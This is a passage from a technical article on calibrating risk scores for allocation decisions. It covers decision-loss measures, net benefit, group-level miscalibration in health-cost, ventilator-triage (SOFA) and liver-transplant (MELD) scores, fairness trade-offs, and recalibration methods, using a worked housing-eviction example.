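Bairaktari and colleagues keep every correction and change how people use the score. Their title refers to full swap regret, which is what a decision-maker could have gained by replacing each action, wherever they took it, with any other action. Their measure, soft-binned calibration decision loss, rounds each score at random to one of the two nearest steps on a grid, with probabilities that keep the average unchanged. On a grid with steps of 0.25, a score of 0.30 becomes 0.25 with probability 80% and 0.50 with probability 20%. The method then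 estimates the decision loss of the rounded scores, ignoring gaps smaller than one step, and chooses the grid so that this loss and the step are about equal. Someone who rounds the same way before acting loses at most about four times the measure.

The table gives their comparison of how fast the estimation error shrinks with T records.

| Measure | Whose loss it limits | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
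| Calibration decision loss | Anyone who acts on the exact score | Does not shrink |
| Square root of smooth calibration error | Anyone who blurs the score before acting | T^(−1/4) |
| Binned ECE | Anyone who rounds the score before acting | T^(−1/3) |
| Cutoff calibration error | Anyone, but only against order-preserving corrections | T^(−1/2) |
| Soft-binned calibration decision loss | Anyone who rounds the score before acting | T^(−1/2) × log T |

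The last rate is for a calibrated score and is slightly slower for others. Bairaktari and colleagues also prove that no measure of this kind can improve on T^(−1/2), so theirs is close to the best possible for large samples. The advantage is less clear for an ordinary agency. With 10,000 records, T^(−1/2) is 0.01 and T^(−1/3) is about 0.046, but log T is about 9, which could cancel the gain. In their experiments, the new measure varied least between samples in most settings. Unlike cutoff calibration error, it also tracked the actual loss when the best correction did not preserve the order of the scores.

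The problem mostly disappears if a model gives only a few distinct scores. With 100 or more people at each score, as in the tenants' three classes, an official can estimate the observed rates directly and calculate the loss for any task.

### Net benefit

Medical researchers usually start from a particular decision instead of the worst one. Net benefit measures the value of treating everyone whose score is at or above a cut-off t:

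net benefit = TP/n − FP/n × t/(1 − t).

TP is the number of treated people who would have the outcome, FP is the number of treated people who would not, and n is the total number of people, treated or not. The cut-off determines both who gets treatment and how much a false positive counts relative to a true positive. A doctor who thinks treatment is worthwhile above a 20% risk is in effect willing to treat four people unnecessarily for each person who needs it, so each false positive counts for 0.20/0.80, or a quarter, of a true positive.

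Treating nobody has a net benefit of zero. Treating everybody has a net benefit of (π − t)/(1 − t), where π is the base rate. A score that does worse than either is harmful, since the doctor could have ignored it. Hoessly (2026), in *Why decision curves cross treat-all and treat-none*, explains when this happens by rewriting the formula as

net benefit = s/(1 − t) × (observed rate at or above the cut-off − t),

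where s is the share of people at or above the cut-off. The score therefore beats treating nobody exactly when the people it selects have an observed rate above t. It beats treating everybody exactly when the people it leaves out have an observed rate below t.

Overestimation can violate the first condition. With doubled scores and a cut-off of 30%, the programme selects the 300 tenants in classes A and B. Only 80 of them, or 26.7%, would lose their homes, so the net benefit is −0.014, which is worse than helping nobody. With correct scores, the programme would select only class A and have a net benefit of +0.014.

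Underestimation can break the second condition. Suppose a cheap advice letter is worth sending to anyone with a risk above 4%. Every tenant qualifies, but if the model halves the scores, class C, with an observed rate of 5%, appears to have a risk of 2.5% and gets no letter. Sending the letter to everyone would then be better than using the scores. Hoessly notes that overestimation does this kind of harm mainly at cut-offs above the base rate, and underestimation mainly at cut-offs below it.

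A weak model can fail in the same way. Hoessly fitted a model with only age and blood pressure to data from SUPPORT, a study of seriously ill hospital patients. For cut-offs between about 10% and 23%, using the model was worse than treating everybody, because the patients it would have left untreated had an observed rate above the cut-off.

Scores can pass both tests and still give much less benefit than correct scores would. With the South's scores too low and a cut-off of 30%, the programme selects 50 people with a rate of 40% and leaves out 950 with a rate of 10%. These scores pass both tests, but their net benefit is 0.007, half of what correct scores would give. Hoessly adds that even a calibrated score can be worse than treating everybody or nobody within a subgroup.

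Net benefit also assumes that the cut-off t reflects real harms and benefits. But when places run out, the cut-off depends on how many people applied, and two models with the same cut-off may select different numbers. Rapsomaniki, White and colleagues (2011) adapt net benefit to a fixed budget in *A framework for quantifying net benefits of alternative prognostic models*. They set each model's cut-off to select the number of people the budget covers, then compare the outcomes among those selected.

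The data covered 171,175 people from 53 studies of cardiovascular disease. One model used age, sex, region and year of birth, and the other added blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. At a cut-off of 20%, the simpler model selected 51.6 people per 1,000 for statins and the fuller model 58.3. With its cut-off raised to 20.96%, the fuller model also selected 51.6 people per 1,000. The observed 10-year risk among the people it selected was then 29.1%, compared with 26.5% for the simpler model. With the same number of prescriptions, the fuller model would have selected about 1.3 more people per 1,000 screened who went on to have heart disease or a stroke.

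The fuller model made almost no difference to people whose risk under the simpler one was below 5% or above 25%, because their risk was too far from the cut-off for the fuller model to change their treatment. For the same reason, Rapsomaniki and colleagues expected imperfect calibration to do little harm at high risks, where patients would get statins anyway.

### Predicting the cost of a decision rule

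Officials often want to know what losses a rule will cause before they adopt it. *Reliable Decisions with Threshold Calibration* (Sahoo, Zhao and colleagues, 2021) studies this for outcomes that are quantities, such as the number of days a patient stays in hospital. The forecast gives each patient a probability for every possible length of stay. A hospital might book a new patient if a current one has at least a 70% chance of leaving within three days, and it can use the forecasts to estimate how often the rule will leave beds empty or double-booked.

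The usual standard for such forecasts is average calibration, which requires that 10% of patients leave before the 10th percentile of their forecast, half before the median, and so on. Forecasts can meet this standard and still give the wrong estimated cost, because forecasts that are too short for some patients can balance out those that are too long for others. Threshold calibration requires the forecasts to be calibrated on average on each side of every possible rule. For example, they must be calibrated among patients given at least a 70% chance of leaving within three days and also among those given less, and likewise for every other percentage and number of days. Sahoo and colleagues prove that forecasts give the right average cost for every rule of this kind, whatever the two types of mistake cost, if and only if they are threshold calibrated.

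The test used 26,089 intensive care stays at a Boston hospital, with 17 measurements from each patient's first 24 hours. It simulated hospitals with 50 limits on length of stay and 50 ratios between the costs of the two mistakes. In the table, the gap is the average difference between a rule's predicted and actual cost, and the cost is what the simulated hospitals incurred when they followed the forecasts. The simple model forecasts a bell curve for each patient, and the flexible model allows more complicated shapes.

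| Correction | Gap, simple model | Cost, simple model | Gap, flexible model | Cost, flexible model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.103 | 0.189 | 0.033 | 0.165 |
| Average calibration | 0.027 | 0.170 | 0.027 | 0.165 |
| Threshold calibration | 0.017 | 0.170 | 0.015 | 0.166 |
| Distribution calibration | 0.033 | 0.173 | 0.077 | 0.188 |

Distribution calibration is the strictest standard because it requires forecasts to be right among patients with identical forecasts. In theory it guarantees a gap of zero, but few patients had similar forecasts under the flexible model, and correcting for so many separate cases made both the gap and the decisions worse.

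Threshold calibration gave the smallest gap for both models, so it predicted the losses from decisions most accurately, but it did not lower those losses compared with average calibration. Its lead is moderate, since the gaps varied by about 0.005 across six random splits of the data.

The resource-allocation experiment used satellite images of night-time lights to predict household wealth at 4,191 locations in six African countries, with aid going to those below a wealth cut-off. Threshold calibration again had the smallest gap of the four, without making the decisions worse. On Naval, a standard test dataset, average calibration widened the flexible model's gap from 0.086 to 0.091, while threshold calibration cut it to 0.042.

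Sahoo and colleagues warn that a decision can have a predictable loss and still be a bad decision, because even a forecast that is the same for every patient can be threshold-calibrated.

For a yes-or-no outcome and a single cut-off, the same idea requires two totals to be right. The scores of the people selected should add up to the number of them who have the outcome, and the same should hold for everyone else. When the South's scores are too low and there are 100 places, the first total is right but the second is too low, because the scores of the other 900 tenants add up to 50.5, while 85 of them would be expected to lose their homes.

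### A check for a fixed budget

Most of these measures prefer the wrong score when a programme has 100 places:

| | Doubled scores | Too low in the South |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.115 | 0.0345 |
| Calibration decision loss | 0.08 | 0.019 |
| Net benefit at a cut-off of 30% | −0.014 | 0.007 |
| Observed rate among the first 100 people | 40% | 30% |

Only the last row, which follows the fixed-budget method, ranks the two correctly. But an official with a single model would not know whether 30% was the best possible result. To find out, the official also has to look at the people who missed out.

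The check uses past records of people who had no help from the programme, and has four steps:

1. Score everyone in the records with the current model, rank them, and mark the people who would have received places.
2. Compare the sum of their scores with the number who had the outcome. A difference means that the programme's forecast is wrong.
3. Compare the observed rates just above and just below the cut-off. If the rate is higher below, the list is in the wrong order where it matters.
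4. In each district or other important group, find the highest scorers who missed out, and compare their observed rate with that of the people who got the last places.

Here are the top 300 tenants on the list when the South's scores are too low:

| People | Score | Place | Predicted losses | Expected losses | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 from North A | 0.40 | Yes | 20 | 20 | 40% |
| 50 from North B | 0.20 | Yes | 10 | 10 | 20% |
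| 50 from North B | 0.20 | No | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 50 from South A | 0.16 | No | 8 | 20 | 40% |
| 100 from South B | 0.08 | No | 8 | 20 | 20% |

The second step shows no problem, but the third does. The last 50 people to get places have a rate of 20%, while the next 100 on the list have a rate of 30%. The fourth step shows where the problem is, since the highest scorers who missed out have a rate of 20% in the North and 40% in the South.

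With the doubled scores, the second step shows that the forecast is wrong. But the rate is 40% just above the cut-off and 20% just below it, and the districts match, so the official should correct the forecast and keep the list unchanged.

Real records would be noisier than these expected numbers. One year of records would be enough to show that the score for class A in the South is too low, because 20 losses are far more than chance would produce if the true rate were 16%. It would be harder to show that these tenants are at higher risk than class B in the North. That difference would be statistically significant only about seven times in ten with one year of records, but almost always with four.

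The fourth step should start at the top of each group's own list, however far down the overall list that is. If the South's scores were a tenth of the true risks, class A there would score 0.04, below class C in the North. The 400 people just below the cut-off would then all be from the North, so their rates would not reveal the problem.

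## Scores that are wrong for some groups: health care, ventilators and livers

Suppose 200 tenants all score 0.30. Half rent privately and have a true risk of 0.40, and the other half rent from the city and have a true risk of 0.20. The score is calibrated, because 60 of the 200, or 30%, are expected to lose their homes. Going by the score alone, a programme with 100 places for these tenants would have to draw lots, and would reach, on average, 30 of the 60. If it gave the places to the private renters, it would reach 40 on average.

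Checks that use only scores and outcomes can't reveal this error, so an official would have to look at the two types of tenant separately.

At each score, the overall observed rate is the average of the groups' rates, weighted by how many people each group has at that score. So if a calibrated score is too low for one group, it must be too high for another. The two errors can differ greatly in size. Suppose 5% of the people who score 0.30 belong to a minority with a true risk of 0.49, and everyone else has a true risk of 0.29. The overall rate is 0.05 × 0.49 + 0.95 × 0.29 = 0.30. The score is 19 percentage points too low for the minority but only 1 point too high for everyone else, so it looks accurate in nearly all of the records.

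A score is calibrated within groups if it equals the observed rate in each group separately. This standard is stricter than overall calibration, but it still depends on choosing the right groups and the right outcome.

### A care programme that predicted spending

American health systems use commercial algorithms to choose patients with complex needs for programmes that offer extra help. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied one such algorithm, which affects millions of patients, and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score.

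*Machine Predictions and Human Decisions* (Autor, 2025) presents data on about 100,000 of these scores and explains how the health system in the study used them. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. For the others above the 55th, their own doctor considered whether the programme would help them. The automatic cut-off works like a fixed budget, because it admits the top 3% of patients whatever their scores.

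The algorithm used a year of a patient's insurance claims, including diagnoses, medications and costs but not race, to predict the cost of the patient's medical care in the next year. Researchers can test the calibration of predicted costs, as they do with probabilities, by comparing them with the average actual costs in each group. At the median score, care cost an average of $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5% of scores, the averages were $35,541 and $34,059. By this test, the scores were roughly calibrated for both groups.

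The scores were wrong as a measure of health because the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally sick White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. If each extra condition added $1,800 to a patient's annual costs, a Black patient with five conditions would cost about as much as a White patient with four, and an accurate forecast of spending would give them the same score.

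Test results also showed that, at equal scores, Black patients had more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anaemia. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons for the lower spending. Poorer patients may struggle to travel to a clinic or take time off work even when they have insurance, and some Black patients have good historical reasons to distrust doctors. In one randomised trial, Black patients accepted more of the recommended preventive care when their doctor was Black.

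The study estimated the effect on places by simulating a correction. Whenever a Black patient just below the cut-off had more chronic conditions than a White patient just above it, the simulation swapped them, until the patients at the margin were equally sick. With the cut-off at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%, so about 29 of every 100 places would go to a different person. The exact figure depends on the assumption that the sickest patients should come first, and on measuring need by the number of conditions, which treats mild and severe illnesses alike.

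The score already predicted spending well, so recalibrating it against spending would have changed very little. The health system needed to predict a different outcome, such as illness.

A housing programme could make the same mistake. In the earlier example, the South's scores were 0.4 times the true risk, perhaps because its courts reported fewer cases. If officials also used those court records to count losses, class A in the South would have a score of 0.16 and a recorded rate of 16%. The programme would pass every step of the fixed-budget check while giving 50 places to the wrong people. Officials could find the error only with another source, such as a survey of former tenants.

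### Ventilators and the SOFA score

Under crisis standards of care, American hospitals that run out of intensive-care capacity stop treating patients in order of arrival and give priority to those most likely to survive. Most of these standards use the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which gives 0 to 4 points for problems in each of six organ systems, for a total of 0 to 24. Patients with low totals go first. Overestimating a patient's risk therefore lowers their priority, whereas in a housing programme it would raise their priority.

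SOFA totals aren't probabilities either, but researchers can compare death rates among patients with the same total. In *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality*, Miller, Han and colleagues (2021) did this for 95,549 patients with 111,885 admissions to 118 American hospitals. They applied three sets of rules that other states and hospitals had widely imitated. The last column shows their estimate of how many Black admissions would wrongly miss top priority, with the share of all Black admissions in brackets.

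| Where the rules came from | SOFA needed for top priority | White patients with top priority who died | Black patients with top priority who died | Black admissions wrongly left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | Below 6 | 3.8% | 2.7% | 2,601 (15.6%) |
| New York | Below 8 | 5.1% | 4.0% | 1,501 (9.0%) |
| Maryland | Below 9 | 5.7% | 4.6% | 1,086 (6.5%) |

Black and White patients were about equally likely to get top priority. Under Pennsylvania's rules, 66.9% of Black admissions and 68.0% of White admissions received it. But in all three systems, Black patients with top priority died less often than White patients with top priority, although the similar shares would have suggested that the rules were fair.

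To estimate how many people had lost priority, Miller and colleagues relaxed the limits for Black patients until Black and White patients with priority had the same odds of death, after adjusting for differences between hospitals, which took two extra points. The figures in the table are for a severe shortage, when hospitals can treat only the top tier. In a mild shortage, when they can treat all but the bottom tier, the figure under Pennsylvania's rules falls to 379, which is still more than half of the 669 Black admissions in that tier.

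These estimates may be too high. Black patients had clearly lower death rates at scores of 0 to 3 and 5, which qualify for top priority under all three systems. Those patients lower the tier's average death rate, so the limit has to rise further for the averages to match.

The study's counts also cover patients who scored 6 or 7, just missing Pennsylvania's limit for top priority. Among them, 9.4% of Black patients died, compared with 11.1% of White patients. The scores are therefore wrong near the limit, where an error can change a patient's priority, but by less than 2 percentage points. A Black patient who scores 6 loses out unfairly to a White patient who scores 5 only if the White patient is in fact more likely to die.

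Part of the cause is probably creatinine, a waste product in the blood that SOFA uses to measure kidney problems. Black patients have higher creatinine on average than White patients with the same kidney function. In Miller and colleagues' data, Black patients had 9% lower odds of death than White patients with the same kidney score.

Other intensive-care scores have a similar fault. Sarkar, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Performance of intensive care unit severity scoring systems across different ethnicities*, tested APACHE IVa and OASIS, which predict each patient's probability of death. For APACHE IVa, the ratio of observed to expected deaths was 0.76 among White patients and 0.67 among African Americans. For OASIS, it was 0.81 among White patients, 0.67 among African Americans and 0.64 among Hispanic patients. The AUC was similar across groups, at 0.86 to 0.89 for APACHE IVa and 0.75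 to 0.77 for OASIS. An AUC calculated within one group measures only how well a score ranks that group's members, so it can't reveal an error that puts one group behind another. Sarkar and colleagues drew part of their data from the same database as Miller and colleagues, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

SOFA's largest errors may involve age. In *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (2025), Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues studied 7,660 patients who needed life support at 22 Midwestern hospitals during the pandemic. They fitted their models on data from the Chicago area and tested them on data from around St. Louis. Among St. Louis patients under 40, the predicted death rate based on SOFA alone was 13%, but 5% died. Among those over 80, the predicted rate was 14%, but 31% died. The younger patients had a higher average SOFA score, 6.25 versus 5.30, so the usual rules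 would tend to put them behind people who were about six times as likely to die.

The study's new score is

SOFA + 0.26 × (age − 18),

which adds 2.6 points for each decade of life. A 30-year-old with a SOFA of 8 scores about 11, and an 80-year-old with a SOFA of 5 scores about 21. SOFA alone would put the 80-year-old first, and the new score reverses the order. In the St. Louis data, it raised the AUC from 0.54, barely better than chance, to 0.62. Predicted and observed deaths also matched well across age groups.

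Adding age did much less to correct the error by race. In St. Louis, 12.0% of Black patients' episodes of life support ended in death, while SOFA predicted 13.6% and the new score predicted 13.4%. In Chicago, the rate was 20.5%, and the new score lowered the prediction from 23.6% to 22.7%.

Many states removed age from their rules after federal civil-rights guidance in 2020 warned against judging patients' worth by age or disability. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the law allows using age to estimate survival. They rule out adding race to the score, for practical, political and legal reasons, and argue that SOFA should be updated to remove the bias. None of the 22 hospitals used crisis standards during the study, so its results show what would have happened under the rules.

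### Livers and MELD 3.0

The Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD) ranks candidates for a liver transplant by their risk of dying while they wait, with the sickest first. The United States adopted it in 2002 and added blood sodium in 2016 to create MELD-Na. Both versions use creatinine, which puts women at a disadvantage. Muscles produce creatinine and kidneys remove it, so a high level usually means the kidneys are working poorly. Women have less muscle on average, so their creatinine can look normal even when their kidneys are working poorly.

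Rodríguez-Perálvarez, de la Rosa and colleagues (2024), in *GEMA-Na and MELD 3.0 severity scores to address sex disparities*, followed 4,697 men and 1,374 women on Spain's national waiting list. The women's kidneys were working less well by a more direct estimate of how much blood they filter, at 65.7 ml a minute compared with 69.6 for the men. Yet the women had lower creatinine, 0.84 mg/dL compared with 0.96, which normally suggests healthier kidneys. Men and women had almost the same average MELD-Na score, but after adjustment for other differences, women had a 57% higher risk of dying or becoming too sick for a transplant within 90 days.

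In Healio's *MELD 3.0 corrects disparity in access to liver transplant for women* (2022), Heimbach, who helped develop the latest version of MELD, gives two reasons besides creatinine for women's disadvantage. Patients with liver cancer, who are more often men, received too much extra priority. Women also tend to be shorter, and a small patient can't use many of the livers that become available.

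MELD 3.0 came into use in July 2023. According to the official *MELD 3.0 and PELD-CR 12 Month Monitoring Report* (Plasencia, 2025), it added sex and albumin, a blood protein, changed the weights of the existing measurements and lowered the maximum creatinine value from 4.0 to 3.0 mg/dL. Women get an extra 1.33 points. It ranked patients only slightly better than the previous version (a C-statistic of 0.869, up from 0.862). In the Spanish data, being a woman was no longer a statistically significant risk factor after accounting for the new score. But only 74 women died or became too sick for a transplant within 90 days, so the study could have missed a smaller remaining difference.

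The early American results were encouraging. Plasencia reports that among women who left the waiting list, the share who left because they received a transplant rose from 59.5% to 65.8%. Among men, it rose from 65.1% to 67.7%. Kwong, another of MELD 3.0's developers, said in AASLD's *Updated Model Reduces Liver Transplant Disparities for Women* that men and women now had the same transplant rates and waiting-list mortality.

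Later studies were less positive. *Sex-based survival disparities persist in liver transplantation* (Di Napoli, Nydam and colleagues, 2026) concludes that MELD 3.0 has not improved women's survival on the waiting list. The table compares its figures with those from UPMC's *MELD 3.0* (2025), which summarises a study at several centres.

| Survival on the waiting list | Women before | Women after | Men before | Men after | Gap before | Gap after |
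|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UPMC, 90 days | 91.5% | 92.1% | 93.6% | 93.2% | 2.1 points | 1.1 points |
| Di Napoli and colleagues, 180 days | 92.94% | 92.26% | 93.89% | 92.77% | 0.95 points | 0.51 points |

Di Napoli and colleagues are right that women still do worse than men. In their data, women's survival fell slightly after the change to MELD 3.0, but men's fell more, so the gap narrowed by nearly half, much as it did in the UPMC study. Their headline result, a 16% higher risk of death for women, averages the periods before and after the change, so it doesn't show the effect of MELD 3.0. The paper also describes the before and after groups as covering equal lengths of time, but they cover about 324 and 417 days of new listings.

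Some of the remaining difference between men and women has little to do with the accuracy of the score. Tanaka, Shane and Lai (2025), in *Sex and body size disparities under MELD 3.0*, analysed 60,159 candidates and found that women's early gains in transplants had faded by September 2024. When they adjusted for height, the difference in transplant rates between men and women disappeared. Even if a score predicted every patient's risk of death correctly, short women would still have fewer suitable livers. Di Napoli and colleagues mention a proposal to give the shortest candidates one or two extra points. If those points made up for a shortage of small livers, MELD would no longer measure only medical risk.

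MELD also leaves out age. In Di Napoli and colleagues' data, the risk of death was 3.5 times as high for candidates aged 65 or over as for those aged 18 to 35. Among candidates with scores above 34, 65% of the older group survived for 180 days, compared with 87.5% of the younger group. Adding age to MELD to improve its calibration would move older people up the list, because livers go to the sickest first, whereas adding it to SOFA would move them down the list for ventilators.

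### Calibration or equal error rates

In all three cases, the scores were wrong for one group. But even scores that are calibrated within every group can seem unfair, because people who need help may be more likely to get it in one group than in another.

Suppose that East and West each have 100 tenants at risk of losing their homes. In East, 60 score 0.50 and 40 score 0.25. In West, 20 score 0.50 and 80 score 0.25. The scores are calibrated in both districts, so the expected number who lose their homes is 40 in East and 30 in West. A programme with 80 places would give one to each tenant who scores 0.50. The table compares this with a rule that gives the tenants who would lose their homes the same chance of a place in both districts.

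| | East, by score | West, by score | East, equal chance | West, equal chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Places | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Expected losses reached | 30 of 40 (75%) | 10 of 30 (33%) | 20 of 40 (50%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |
| Places for people who would keep their homes | 30 of 60 (50%) | 10 of 70 (14%) | 20 of 60 (33%) | 25 of 70 (36%) |
| Rate of loss among people served, without help | 50% | 50% | 50% | 37.5% |

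When the programme allocates places by score, it misses 25% of the people in East who would lose their homes and 67% of those in West. Under the equal-chance rule, it misses half in each district. But that rule moves 20 places from people in East with a 50% risk to people in West with a 25% risk, so the expected number of people reached who would otherwise lose their homes falls from 40 to 35. The rate of the other error, giving a place to someone who would have kept their home, still differs slightly between the districts.

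Work by Chouldechova and by Kleinberg and colleagues in 2016 and 2017 showed that this conflict is general. When groups have different base rates, an imperfect score can't be calibrated within each group and also meet both standards of equal treatment. For risk scores, these standards require the average score to be the same in every group among people who will have the outcome, and also among people who won't. In the example, tenants who would lose their homes have an average score of 0.44 in East and 0.33 in West.

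Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, calculate how large the conflict is. For any score that is calibrated overall,

imbalance + miscalibration within groups = Brier score × (East's share of people with the outcome − East's share of people without it).

Imbalance is a weighted sum of two gaps between the groups' average scores, one among people who have the outcome and one among people who don't. Miscalibration is a weighted sum of the gaps between the groups' observed rates at each score. In the example, the Brier score is 0.2125. East has 40 of the 70 people who would lose their homes, or 57.1%, and 60 of the 130 who wouldn't, or 46.2%. The difference between these shares, before rounding, is about 0.110, so the right-hand side is 0.2125 × 0.110, or about 0.023. Because the scores are calibrated within both districts, the whole 0.023 must be imbalance.

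Adjusting the scores to reduce the imbalance makes them miscalibrated, unless the adjustment also makes them more accurate. Elzayn and Goldin found that many standard fairness adjustments mostly trade one problem for the other, and that the total of the two tends to grow when accuracy falls. Better predictions reduce that total. But the formula can hide unfairness, because gaps in opposite directions cancel out.

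People who favour calibration within groups argue that a score should mean the same thing for everyone. If 0.30 means a 40% risk for private renters and a 20% risk for city renters, an official who knows this has a reason to treat the two groups differently. Supporters of equal error rates start with the people who need help. They argue that two tenants who are both going to lose their homes are alike in the way that matters, so living in West shouldn't reduce one tenant's chance of a place. Both sides assume that the recorded outcome is the right one to measure. If officials had applied either standard to spending instead of health, they would have missed the problem that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

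Equalising error rates reduces a programme's benefit more when its budget is fixed, especially if it has better information about one group. *Fairness in Limited Resources Settings* proves that the loss from giving people with the outcome the same chance of a place in every group can be arbitrarily large. Suppose there are 100 places for two groups of 1,000 people, and 100 people in each group will have the outcome. In one group, good records identify those 100 people exactly. The other group has no useful records, so everyone in it scores 0.10.

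| Rule | Places, good records | Places, no records | Outcomes reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest scores first | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Equal chance for people with the outcome | 9 | 91 | 18 |
| Proportional fairness | 50 | 50 | 55 |
| Equal share of achievable outcomes | 50 | 50 | 55 |

The equal-chance rule gives most of the places to the group with no records, because a place there is only a tenth as likely to reach someone with the outcome. If the outcome were rarer, the loss would be greater. Base rates are equal in this example, so the right-hand side of Elzayn and Goldin's formula is zero. But a programme that serves the highest scores first treats the groups very differently. In the group with good records, people who will have the outcome score far higher than their counterparts in the other group, and people who won't have it score lower, so the two gaps cancel.

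The last two rules are compromises that limit how many outcomes are lost. Proportional fairness maximises the product of the groups' success rates, so no group can end up with almost nothing. The other rule achieves the same fraction of the outcomes possible in each group if that group had all the places, which here are 100 and 10. Both rules still give up 45 of the 100 outcomes, and whether that is worthwhile is a moral question that mathematics can't settle.

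Another standard compares outcome rates across groups, both among the people selected and among those refused. Benger and Ligett (2026), in *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores*, point out that a single cut-off usually makes these rates unequal even when the scores are calibrated within each group. Suppose a programme serves everyone who scores at least 0.20. If half of one district's selected tenants are class A and half are class B, their outcome rate is 30%. If one-fifth of another district's are class A and four-fifths are class B, their rate is 24%. The scores are correct in both districts, and the rates differ only because the first has a larger share of people at the highest risk. Miller and colleagues' method of matching average death rates could therefore suggest a bias where none exists. Benger and Ligett's algorithm finds the best decisions that make the rates equal, using separate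 rules for each group and lotteries where necessary. It can also choose the decisions that come closest to equal error rates.

When a programme has limited places, it is usually best to keep the score calibrated within groups and address fairness in the rule that allocates places. Officials can then still forecast outcomes and see how much worse each rule would make them, whereas adjusting the score to equalise error rates hides that loss. The rule could, for example, reserve some places for people from disadvantaged areas, as Miller and colleagues suggest for intensive care. Where the law forbids separate rules for different groups, better data may be the only option. More accurate measurements of kidney function could correct errors in both SOFA and MELD without giving anyone points for race or sex.

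## Correcting a miscalibrated score

Recalibration replaces each score with an estimate of how often the outcome occurs among people with that score. Like a calibration check, it requires records of people who did not receive the programme's help. Officials should also exclude the records used to train the model, because a model can look well calibrated on those records and still be miscalibrated for other people.

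It helps to look for the cause of a miscalibration before correcting the score. Mishra, McClelland and colleagues (2021), in *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, advise against recalibrating automatically, because the error may come from a fixable measurement problem. If the South's scores are too low because its courts report fewer cases, the county should try to get the missing cases before recalibrating.

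### Three standard corrections

Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, uses the line fitted for the calibration slope to correct every score:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds.

For the model that scored the three classes at 0.64, 0.20 and 0.011, b is 0.5 and a is −0.69, so the correction takes the square root of the odds and halves it. A score of 0.64 has odds of 1.78. The square root is 1.33, and half of that gives odds of 0.67, or a probability of 40%. The other two scores become 20% and 5%, so the correction is exact.

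The method needs few records because it estimates only two numbers. Mishra and colleagues simulated a score that was too high everywhere, and 500 records gave almost as much improvement as 10,000. But the method assumes that the errors follow a straight line in log-odds. The errors in the doubled scores don't, so logistic recalibration turns those scores into about 43%, 17% and 5.4% instead of 40%, 20% and 5%, however many records there are. As long as b is positive, recalibration keeps everyone in the same order and creates no ties.

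Isotonic regression assumes only that risk never falls as the score rises. It starts with the observed rate at each score. Wherever a higher score has a lower rate than the score below it, the method merges the two groups and gives everyone in them the combined rate, repeating this until no such pair remains. In the earlier example of 200 people, the observed rates at scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40 were 15%, 15%, 40% and 30%. Isotonic regression merges the last two groups, where 22 of 60 people had the outcome, and gives all 60 a score of 0.367. It is more flexible than logistic recalibration but needs more data because it can fit chance variation.

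Merging also creates ties. If that programme had 20 places, they would go to the 20 people at 0.40 under the original scores, but after the correction 60 people would tie for them. The programme could break the tie by original score or by lottery. If the original scores were right and the dip was due to chance, using the original scores would reach 8 expected outcomes and a lottery would reach 6.7. If the dip was real, the figures would be 6 and 7.3. Isotonic regression assumes that such dips are due to chance, so breaking ties by the original score is more consistent with the method.

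Histogram binning sorts people into score ranges and gives everyone in a range the outcome rate observed there. It assumes that people in the same range have similar risks, and it needs enough people in each range to estimate the rate. Everyone in a range ties, and a lower range can end up ranked above a higher one. In the 200-person example, using one bin per score would rank the people at 0.30 ahead of those at 0.40, based on only 20 people in the higher-scoring group.

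A correction that keeps people in the same order can't improve the ranking. The corrections differ in their effects when the ranking is wrong. The table uses the earlier example of scores that are too low in the South, with 100 places and enough records to know the observed rates exactly.

| Correction | Who gets the last 50 places | Expected losses reached |
|---|---|---|
| None, or logistic | North B | 30 |
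| Isotonic, original score breaks ties | North B | 30 |
| Isotonic, lottery among ties | Drawn from South A and North B | 33.3 |
| One bin for all scores above 0.10 | All 100 places drawn from North A, North B and South A | 30 |
| One bin for each score | South A | 40 |

Using one bin per score works here only because no score occurs in both districts. In real data, people from both districts would share most scores, and binning would average the two districts' rates.

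### The best use of a score alone

Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove that no rule using only the score can beat recalibrating it exactly and then applying the ideal cut-off, t\*. If the calibration curve never falls, moving the cut-off on the original scores does equally well. When the number of places is fixed, the equivalent rule is to rank people by the observed rate at their score. If the curve rises throughout, this ranking is the same as the original one, so recalibration improves only the forecast.

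The proof allows corrections that change the order in which people are ranked. Mishra and colleagues would not call such a correction recalibration, because they think it fundamentally changes the model. An official who wants to correct the South's scores has to accept changing the model in this way.

In tests on hate-speech detection, Perez-Lebel and colleagues found that isotonic regression led to better decisions than four other recalibration methods, two of them more elaborate, and was at least ten times faster. Methods that also used the text, such as retraining the last layer of the language model, produced larger gains. They can distinguish between cases with the same score and so reduce grouping loss, which no correction based on the score alone can do.

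### Corrections aimed at the cut-off

Logistic recalibration fits all the records at once, so it may fit well where most people are and badly near the cut-off. Mishra and colleagues propose two versions that focus on the cut-off. The weighted version gives each person a weight of

exp(−(o − t\*)² / λ),

where o is a smoothed estimate of the observed rate at the person's score, and λ controls how quickly the weight falls away from the cut-off. With t\* at 0.30 and λ at 0.01, someone whose observed rate is 0.30 has a weight of 1, and someone at 0.40 has a weight of 0.37. The constrained version first finds the highest net benefit that any cut-off on the score could achieve. It then fits a and b as usual, but allows only values that bring the net benefit within one standard error of that maximum.

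The table gives their simulation results with 5,000 records and a cut-off of 0.30. The figures are net benefit divided by the base rate, so a perfect risk score would have a value of 1.

| Error in the original score | Original | Logistic | Weighted | Constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too low near the cut-off, too high elsewhere | 0.430 | 0.455 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Too low everywhere | 0.475 | 0.511 | 0.523 | 0.524 |
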